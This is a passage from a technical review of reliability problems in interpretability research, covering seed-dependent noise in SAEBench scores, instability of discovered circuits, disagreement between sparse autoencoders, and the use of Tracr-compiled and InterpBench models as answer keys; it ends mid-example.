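A new method can beat even a carefully tuned baseline because of a lucky run. Researchers in other parts of machine learning have known this for years. In 2017, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych repeatedly trained two leading systems for finding names in text, changing only the random seed. Scores for the same system differed by about a percentage point, enough to make it look either state of the art or mediocre. They asked authors to publish the distribution of scores over many runs instead of a single score. A year later, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, ten times with identical settings. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the averages looked like results from two different algorithms. Henderson and colleagues called for more runs,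 significance tests and full disclosure of settings.

Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues added in 2021 that random variation in scores comes from how researchers split the data and search for good settings, as well as from the seed. They recommended varying as many of these choices as possible and reporting how often one method beats the other.

Interpretability results can vary for at least five reasons:

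- *Evaluation seed:* a benchmark may test a random selection of features or train its own classifiers, so it can give the same SAE different scores.
- *Training seed:* two SAEs that start from different random weights can end up with different features.
- *Sampled prompts:* a circuit discovery method sees only some of the sentences that express a task.
- *Phrasing:* the same task can be worded in many ways.
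- *Analysis settings:* researchers choose, for instance, whether to replace activations with an average or with values from another input.

An error bar usually covers only one or two of these, and readers need to know which.

### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) expanded the usual comparison of reconstruction and sparsity into eight metrics and has become the standard benchmark for SAEs.

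| Metric | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a feature, then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classifies texts using only the one, two or five most relevant features |
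| RAVEL | Edits one fact about a city, such as its country, and checks that other facts stay the same |
| Feature absorption | Looks for general features, such as "starts with S", that fail on some words because other features have taken them over |
| Unlearning | Suppresses features related to biology and checks that the model loses biology knowledge but little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a classifier that mixes up profession and gender, then zeroes the gender features and measures how much of the bias disappears |
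| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroes the features most relevant to one class, such as one profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse |

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on these eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but did best on five of the eight.

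They also required every metric to be deterministic, so that anyone who repeats a test gets the same number. Fixing the seed achieves this, but the number still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their metrics are noisy, and recommend comparing designs at several levels of sparsity rather than relying on one pair of SAEs.

### Scoring one SAE five times

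In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped build SAEBench, measured the noise in its main tests. Chanin ran each test five times on the same published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation seed, so any difference between a test's five scores had to come from the test itself.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
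|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 features zeroed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 features zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column answers a practical question. If someone scores two SAEs once each, how far apart must the scores be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation? When each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With only five runs, s is itself a rough estimate, so Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% cut-off is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96. The threshold is therefore

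2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For TPP with 50 features, s is 0.021 and the threshold for a difference between two scores is 0.083. The average score is 0.094, so another SAE would need to score almost twice that for a single comparison to be evidence that it is better.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3 s with three runs and about 1.5 s with five. (The paper prints 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which leave out the factor of √2.) Five runs would lower the TPP threshold to about 0.03. These thresholds assume a single comparison chosen in advance. A leaderboard of 20 equally good SAEs contains 190 pairs, and about nine or ten of them would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

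Researchers shouldn't simply copy a threshold from this table. Chanin writes that the noise differs by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, but the paper's own results vary more. For TPP with 50 features, the standard deviation was 0.025 on a smaller Gemma SAE and 0.003 on one for Llama-3.1-8B.

RAVEL's combined score had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across seeds, but the two parts it averages varied much more. The standard deviation was 0.019 for the share of edits that change the intended fact and 0.018 for the score for leaving other facts alone. If the errors in the two parts were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The errors must therefore almost cancel, presumably because a seed that produces stronger edits changes both the intended fact and the others more often. Anyone who cares about only one part can't rely on the combined score's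 small error bar.

A better-designed test can remove much of the noise. SAEBench's original sparse probing test uses five datasets. The newer version, sae-probes, uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, with more carefully chosen classifier settings. When probes used one feature, its standard deviation was about a ninth of the original's.

Large differences exceed the noise even in the noisier tests. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka-style SAEs beat other designs by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Chanin's SAE scored 0.263 on SCR with 20 features zeroed, so a 30% advantage over that score would be about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.03. Evaluation noise is therefore unlikely to explain the reported SCR advantage, although Chanin has other reasons for distrusting SCR.

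### Training each SAE three times

Repeating the evaluation doesn't show whether a design is better or one SAE happened to train well, so Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, with different seeds. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. Chanin scored nine snapshots of each SAE, all taken after a warm-up period, which gave 108 scores per metric.

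Chanin then divided each metric's variance into three parts: differences between the four variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run. A metric is useful for choosing a variant only if differences between variants account for a reasonably large share of the variance. In simulations of pure noise, that share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials.

Only seven of the 34 metrics passed that mark, counting each setting of a test as a separate metric. Three of the seven measure reconstruction in closely related ways, and a fourth measures the share of features that ever activate. The other three are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's combined score. For the original sparse probing test with one feature, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the variant for only 5%.

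For nine of the 34 metrics, the best variant was different with each of the three seeds. As Chanin points out, this alone is weak evidence against the suite. If winners were random, all three would differ 3/8 of the time, or for about 13 metrics. Another nine metrics had the same winner with all three seeds, compared with about two expected by chance, so the suite does contain some information.

The four variants might also be about equally good, in which case metrics that fail to separate them are correct. The variants do differ in reconstruction, where their ranking was the same on all three seeds. But a different variant did best on sae-probes with five features, also on every seed. More seeds won't resolve a disagreement between two consistent metrics, so researchers have to decide which property they want.

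The metrics agreed more across four SAEs with larger differences in design and sparsity, where the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants. The low agreement on similar variants is a problem for gradual progress, since most proposals for better SAEs are small changes. Repeating the training is practical at this scale. Training the 12 SAEs took about 36 hours on a single GPU, although scoring all the snapshots took much longer.

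### How much do circuits change?

Discovered circuits vary even when the model isn't retrained. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. Replacing the activation on an edge has some effect on the model's output for each sentence. Researchers want the average effect over all sentences that express the task, but they can only estimate it from a sample of those sentences. They then keep the edges with the largest estimated effects.

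Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on individual sentences. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across sentences of about half its average. With EAP, which only estimates these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. This variation alone need not make a circuit unreliable. If the standard deviation is half the average, a sample of 1,000 sentences gives a standard error of about 1.6% of the average. Applying the cut-off is probably the harder step, because when many edges have nearly equal scores, tiny errors determine which of them enter the circuit.

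To measure how much whole circuits change, they used the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one of them

If two circuits of 100 edges each share 72 edges, they contain 128 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 72/128, or about 0.56. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and completing a year so that it is later than a given one. In one experiment, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and found a circuit for each sample. In another they generated new datasets, and in a third they paraphrased the prompts.

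| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Share of cases where the circuit and the full model gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. But the rows aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement. On that task, circuits in one of the Llama models gave a different answer from the full model about three-quarters of the time, so leaving the task out would make the paraphrasing row look better.

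Analysis settings mattered even more. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet each matched the full model's answers about 80% of the time. Neither circuit's error bars could have shown this difference, because they don't measure the effect of changing the settings.

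Méloux and colleagues recommend that authors resample their data at least 100 times and report the average overlap and the variation in performance. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. This threshold would need to account for circuit size, because two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.82 and pass, whereas two with 5% of the edges would have an overlap of about 0.03.

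### Reducing the noise with CEAP

Some of this variation comes from the way EAP-IG estimates an edge's importance. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a correction called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Both methods measure the gradient at several steps between the altered sentence and the original, but they combine the measurements differently:

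EAP-IG score = total change in the activation × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in the activation during that step × gradient at that step)

Suppose the activation moves from 0 to 1 in two steps. In the first step, it moves from 0 to 0.9 and the gradient is 0. In the second, it moves from 0.9 to 1 and the gradient is 2. The output doesn't change during the first step and rises by 0.2 during the second, so CEAP gives the edge a score of 0.2. EAP-IG multiplies the total activation change of 1 by the average gradient of 1 and gives the edge a score of 1, which is five times the actual change in output.

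Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP ranks components by their true effects whenever those effects are additive, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. They then drew four samples of 1,000 sentences from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, again using the Jaccard index. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues also note that a method could get perfect overlap by choosing the same circuit for every task, so stability matters only if the circuit is also faithful.

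Part of the apparent variation in faithfulness comes from its formula, which divides by the size of the full model's preference. Like Miller and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found a poor fit on some individual sentences, with an error of about 80 on one of them (0 would mean perfect agreement with the full model). They attribute most such extremes to sentences on which the full model has almost no preference, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

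Suppose the full model scores the right verb above the wrong one by 0.50 on one sentence and by 0.01 on another, and the circuit's margin is 0.05 smaller on both. The relative error is 10% on the first and 500% on the second, so the average is 255%. Dividing the summed errors by the summed full-model margins gives 0.10/0.51, or about 20%. Wu and colleagues prefer the second calculation. It is less sensitive to sentences where the full model's margin is small, but it lets an overshoot on one sentence cancel a shortfall on another, so authors should still publish the unscaled error for each sentence.

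### When different wordings use different circuits

CEAP doesn't solve the problem of phrasing. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from various templates for the same task and found a circuit for each one. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentences fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none across groups. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in another small model.

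In one reported example, a circuit fails on another wording. One circuit came from "The senators like to watch television shows and", and another from "The teachers the parent", which could continue "knows". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the second sentence, the full model scored the right verb form 0.120 higher than the wrong one, and the sentence's own circuit scored it 0.072 higher. The circuit from the first sentence scored the wrong form 0.224 higher.

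Wu and colleagues interpret this as the borrowed circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction, but the circuit may have had no effect. During the test, everything outside the circuit kept its activations from an altered sentence for which the other verb form was correct, so the model could prefer the wrong form even if the circuit did nothing. The circuit did not transfer under either interpretation.

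These results can be consistent with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that fit whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences. Suppose that half of the sentences in a dataset use edges 1 to 10 and the other half use edges 11 to 20. A method that averages over the dataset will find all 20 edges every time, so the circuit will look stable even though no sentence uses all of it.

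More sentences would make that circuit more precise without making it a better explanation. Researchers should instead report results for each template separately and test a circuit on templates they didn't use to find it. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That is plausible, but a large number of templates isn't enough to show it, since many templates might share a few circuits, as the two groups in GPT-2 Small suggest.

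They also tested whether sparse models, which have very few nonzero weights and tend to have smaller circuits, use one circuit for all templates. The task was to close a string in code with the right kind of quotation mark. Circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.31 on average in a sparse model, compared with 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar performance. Increasing sparsity further raised the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks, so the models may just have been reusing the same components for more purposes.

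### SAEs that disagree about the features

SAEs raise a similar problem, because two SAEs can work equally well and contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder both gave the same pair, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

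SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while SAEs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. A researcher who trained only one SAE might therefore miss an interpretable feature or mistake an accident of training for a basic part of the model. Seeds had more features in common with an older type of SAE or longer training, and fewer with larger dictionaries.

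Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can get similar benchmark scores while learning different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens of activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction and several other SAEBench scores came close to those of the full-data SAEs. But for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those of the full-data SAE, rising to 29% with 50 million. Either the metrics are too crude to detect important differences between SAEs, or very different SAEs are about equally useful.

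### Noise, or more than one answer?

Some variation is measurement noise. A particular SAE has a single true score on a particular test, and averaging enough runs will recover it. Other variation occurs because there is no single circuit or dictionary to find. Averaging is then the wrong remedy, because the average of two valid explanations may not be a valid explanation.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. Both SAEs must have the same objective, their samples must represent that objective accurately, training must find the best solution, and the best solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. More data helps the samples represent the objective accurately, but it can't make the best solution unique.

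Map coordinates show how the fourth can fail. One person records how far north and east a town lies, and another records how far northeast and northwest. Their directions differ but describe the same plane, so neither set is the true one. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in SAEs. The features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction, and they clustered in small subspaces that did recur across seeds. If so, researchers may be able to make reliable claims about a subspace even when they can't make them about its individual features.

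A practical way to tell the two kinds of variation apart is to collect more data and see whether the disagreement disappears. The rise from 2% to 29% in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment suggests that a shortage of data explains part of the disagreement between SAEs. But Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features unique to one SAE fell more and more slowly as they added SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted their results significantly better than one that falls to zero, as we would expect if some features always depend on the seed. However, nine SAEs are too few to be sure where the curve ends.

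The evidence is less clear for circuits. Méloux and colleagues sometimes found two separate clusters of overlap scores in GPT-2 Small, which could mean that the method was switching between two valid circuits. They acknowledge that a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern. They suggest reporting a range of possible circuits instead of one, which would be appropriate under either explanation.

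Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an explanation is unique. In the tiny network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, either of two components reproduces the behaviour. A discovery method that always broke ties in favour of the first would return the same circuit every time, so its error bar would be zero.

### Stable scores can still be wrong

Error bars measure how much a score changes when researchers repeat a test, so they can't reveal whether a metric consistently measures the wrong thing. For example, TPP scores with 500 features varied by only about 3% when Chanin changed the evaluation seed, and the same Matryoshka variant scored best with all three training seeds. But when Chanin trained a separate set of four SAEs for longer, all four scores declined during training. The decline could be real if training makes concepts harder to separate, but a designer who followed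 this metric would prefer an SAE that had barely been trained. Chanin recommends abandoning TPP and SCR, partly because of further failures on artificial data with known features.

Chanin also deliberately damaged a working SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction. Sparse probing with five features gave the damaged SAE 0.857 and the original 0.858, and automated interpretability gave both 0.790. Both tests depend on when a feature is active, not on its direction. The score on RAVEL, which uses the directions to edit facts, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Someone who planned to steer a model with these features would not discover the damage by repeating the first two tests with more seeds.

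Circuits can also be consistent without being informative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani examined six tasks in five language models. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples. These circuits were very consistent, covering 88.6% of the components selected for an individual example in the median case.

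But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. On average, zeroing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. Many of the shared components were MLP blocks that seem to matter for almost everything. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and another discovery method had an overlap of only 0.23 on the same task. The circuit therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

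When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons in the MLP blocks instead of whole components, the resulting circuits were much more specific but less stable. In the median case, they covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example. A rule that required circuits to be stable would favour whole components, even though they reveal less about how the model performs a particular task. Authors could guard against this by also reporting how much damage a circuit for an unrelated task does.

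## How does Tracr build a transformer whose algorithm is known?

Researchers can get an answer key for circuits by choosing an algorithm and then building a network that runs it. Such a network is a *known-mechanism model*, meaning that researchers know its algorithm or features in advance. The best-known tool for building one is Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler developed at Google DeepMind. It converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without any training.

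### A programming language for transformers

The programs are in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed so that each operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length using three main kinds of operation:

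- *Elementwise operations* change each position separately, as an MLP does. Multiplying the positions in "hello" by 3, for example, gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.
- *Select* compares every pair of positions and records which pairs meet a condition. This corresponds to an attention head's choice of where to look.
- *Aggregate* takes the selected positions and averages their values, which corresponds to what the head then copies.

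To reverse a word, a RASP program selects, for each position, the one equally far from the other end and copies the letter there. RASP has no loops whose number of steps depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Lindner and colleagues' main example is frac_prevs, which calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
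frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input x, a, c, x, the program works like this:

| Current token | is_x | Tokens selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | x | 1/1 = 1 |
| a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
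| c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 2/4 = 1/2 |

### From program to weights

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Tracr treats this vector as a set of labelled storage slots, and compiles a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph that shows which variables depend on which. In frac_prevs, the tokens feed into is_x, which feeds into frac_prevs together with the positions.
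2. It lists the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are. With inputs of up to three tokens, for instance, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It turns each operation into a component. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which works as a lookup table for categories and approximates functions of numbers with straight-line segments. A select and its aggregate become an attention head.
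4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them throughout the network.
6. It fills in the weight matrices of a standard transformer, though one without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models include.

The programmer also chooses how to store each variable. A *categorical* variable gets one direction per possible value, with a 1 in the direction for the current value and 0 in the rest. A *numerical* variable gets a single direction, and its value is the activation along that direction. In the frac_prevs program, the tokens and positions are categorical, while the variables is_x and frac_prevs are numerical, because a head can average numbers but not categories.

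A RASP program either selects a position or doesn't, whereas a real attention head spreads its attention over all positions using a function called softmax. To approximate this selection, Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and the others 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. After softmax, an unselected position receives e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much attention as a selected one, which is practically nothing. If a program selects no positions, the head attends to a special token at the start of the input.

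The compiled frac_prevs model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input and a constant, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The standard architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and begins with attention, but this program needs its MLP first. Two of the four layers therefore do nothing:

| Layer | What it writes | Values for x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | Nothing | – |
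| MLP 1 | is_x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | frac_prevs | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | Nothing | – |

### Marking a circuit edge by edge

Because the algorithm is known, researchers can check a circuit discovery method's results against it. The method is wrong if it leaves out the edge from MLP 1 to Attention 2, which carries is_x, or if it includes an edge from Attention 1, which contributes nothing.

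Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC in this way on frac_prevs and on a program that reverses lists. They split attention heads into smaller parts and counted 10 edges in the frac_prevs circuit and 15 in the reversal circuit. They used AUC to measure how well ACDC ranked the circuit's edges above the others. When ACDC replaced activations with values from another input, it scored 0.68 on frac_prevs and 0.20 on reversal, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When it replaced them with zeros, it scored a perfect 1.00 on both.

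Miller and colleagues traced the problem to the answer key. In frac_prevs, one edge goes directly from the input to Attention 2, and the head uses only each token's position from it. The first position is the same in every input, so replacing this edge's activation with its value on another input changes nothing, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the information. Conmy and colleagues' answer key included all the edges that matter when activations are replaced with zeros. Miller and colleagues made a second key with only the edges that matter when activations are replaced with their values on another input. ACDC and two other methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

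So even when researchers know the whole program, they have to decide what counts as part of the circuit. The choice of coordinates raises a similar problem. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives the example of a network that detects an A followed by a B. If one coordinate already records "A then B", the explanation needs only that coordinate. If the coordinates only record "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B", the explanation needs the product of the two. Both explanations describe the same computation correctly, so a benchmark that accepts only one would mark down a correct explanation.

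Other researchers have used compiled models to check their methods before applying them to trained ones. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) tested a pruning method on four programs and recovered every neuron in the circuits for copying, reversing and swapping. The fourth compiled model got only 42% of its task right, and the pruned circuit had the same accuracy, as a faithful circuit should.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used RASP to write six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and measured whether the activations of two groups of networks were similar enough to suggest a shared algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among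 the sorting networks but 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The measure could therefore distinguish networks that reached nearly the same answers with different algorithms, which Sun and Toneva could confirm only because they had chosen the algorithms themselves.

### Compressing the residual stream

Trained networks are thought to store many features in fewer dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. Tracr does the opposite by reserving separate directions for every variable. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. They kept all the original weights and trained a single matrix W, which squeezes the residual stream from D dimensions to d whenever a layer writes to it and expands it again whenever a layer reads from it. Training minimised

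loss = error in the final output + sum over layers of (original layer output − compressed layer output)²

The second term was supposed to keep the algorithm the same. The frac_prevs model lost almost no accuracy when compressed from 14 dimensions to six. In a version with eight dimensions, the input direction for "x" and the variables is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept dimensions of their own, while the directions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs to tell apart, disappeared. The positions overlapped, as theories of superposition predict for features that never occur together. The directions for "x" and is_x also overlapped somewhat, presumably because they carry almost the same information.

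The result was less encouraging for a program that sorts numbers by working out where each one belongs in the sorted list and then moving it there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The compressed model seemed to store the target position as a single number, whereas the original stored it as a category, with one direction for each place in the list.

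Training had therefore changed part of the mechanism, even though the loss penalised such changes. As Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, Tracr's labels are then no longer an exact answer key. This makes it very hard to build a realistic model with a known algorithm, because the training that makes a network more realistic can also change its mechanism.

### Who writes the programs?

A useful benchmark needs many programs, and RASP is hard to write because it is so unlike ordinary programming languages. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to have language models do it. They chose 121 simple algorithms, kept 20 as examples for the prompt and tested models on the other 101. A program had to pass five checks:

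1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 inputs, according to a Python program that the researchers wrote by hand.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that Tracr can't translate correctly.
4. It compiles into a transformer.
5. The transformer gives the same outputs as the program on the same 1,000 inputs.

GPT-4-turbo did best, writing 57 correct programs with up to five attempts at each. It got 96% right when it wrote the same algorithms in Python, so the difficulty was mostly with RASP. It succeeded mostly on the easy programs, and its score fell to 29% when Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each program by its number of RASP operations. They wrote the missing programs themselves and released all 121 with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters.

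They expected language models to improve at this, and AI agents can now do without RASP. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write transformer weights directly in code, without training. It made two attempts at each of 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, and all 26 networks got every one of 2,000 new examples right. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for instance, it used a version of Euclid's algorithm that repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters. To test whether people could understand the networks, the team had a fresh session of Claude rebuild each one from a description of at most 200 words, and the rebuilt networks were also perfectly accurate.

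A shortage of programmers is therefore no longer a major obstacle to building models whose mechanisms are known, although a compiler still gives a stronger guarantee that a network matches its description. The harder problem is that nobody has a complete algorithm for most language tasks. Claude's network for judging whether a film review is positive relied on 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a crude rule for words like "not". Its networks for detecting paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer.

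### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP. A RASP program produces a definite output for each position, whereas a language model produces probabilities, and many of its components only make some words slightly more or less likely. RASP's all-or-nothing attention also suits language models poorly. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) needed a new dialect with softmax to represent trained transformers faithfully as programs.

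A compiled model's weights also look very different from those of a normally trained transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, none of its features are in superposition, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. They compared the weights of one MLP in a compiled frac_prevs model with those in a transformer trained normally on the same task, and the distributions were clearly different. Compression doesn't fix this, because components that were entirely zero remain so. They therefore trained more natural models to follow Tracr programs.

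### Scoring well for the wrong reason

These regularities can make a bad method look good. For example, a method that keeps every component that ever writes a nonzero value would pick out exactly the right components on frac_prevs, MLP 1 and Attention 2. In a trained transformer, practically every component writes nonzero values, so the same method would return the whole network.

Something close to this happened in one evaluation. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect AUC of 1.0 on four compiled programs. Its answer key counted part of an attention head as in the circuit if that part wrote anything non-trivial to the residual stream. Measuring the size of each part's output, without an SAE, would therefore also have earned a perfect score. The SAE method may still work on trained models, but this test provides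 little evidence that it does.

Tuning a method on compiled models could do more harm. Researchers might use them to choose ACDC's threshold, the smallest effect an edge must have to stay in the circuit. But Conmy and colleagues found that, with zero replacement, every threshold above zero recovered the compiled circuits perfectly. Unneeded edges in these models have no effect, so any such threshold separates them from the rest. The choice matters much more in GPT-2 Small, where many edges have nearly equal effects.

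Using zeros in ACDC raised its scores to 1.00 on the compiled models but lowered its AUC from 0.87 to 0.54 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. The answer key for the GPT-2 task is human-made and imperfect, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the best setting for compiled models can be a bad one for trained models.

Compiled models are even easier for featurizers, because each variable is stored in its own coordinates of the residual stream. Someone could find is_x by looking at the coordinates one at a time, which rarely works in a language model. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream, which mixes the variables across coordinates without changing what the network computes. This would defeat methods that rely on single coordinates, but the variables would still be at right angles and the network would still run only one small program.

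A method can also learn the regularities from data. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a model to recover each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of the model's answers computed the same function as the original. However, the model was trained only on Tracr's weights, and Thurnherr and Riesen stress that weights learned through training are much denser and less structured.

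Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a "minimum bar" for an interpretability method. Thurnherr and Scheurer similarly recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them. They argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failing on TracrBench would be strong evidence against a method.

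That is usually reasonable, but a method may depend on something that only trained models have. The SAE method above, for example, normally compares inputs that require the circuit with inputs that don't. A compiled model has only one task and runs its circuit on every input, so the researchers had to simulate that part of their method. A method that fails for this kind of reason might still work on a language model.

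## How does InterpBench make known-circuit models resemble trained ones?

Compiled models have known circuits but look nothing like trained networks, and compressing them to look more natural can change the algorithm they implement. To build InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers by gradient descent, with a penalty throughout training for computing answers differently from a Tracr program.

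### Training a network to follow an algorithm

The technique comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, who called it *interchange intervention training* (IIT). They wanted to build what people already know about a task into a network, partly so that it would generalise better. Researchers first decide which part of the network should hold each variable of the algorithm. Every training step then uses two inputs, a base and a source:

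1. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one variable the value it would have on the source input.
2. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations assigned to that variable with their values on the source input.
3. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's.

MIB uses swaps like these to score explanations of finished networks. IIT makes them a training target.

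Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are true. It has two hidden units, one assigned to each input, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1:

first unit = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

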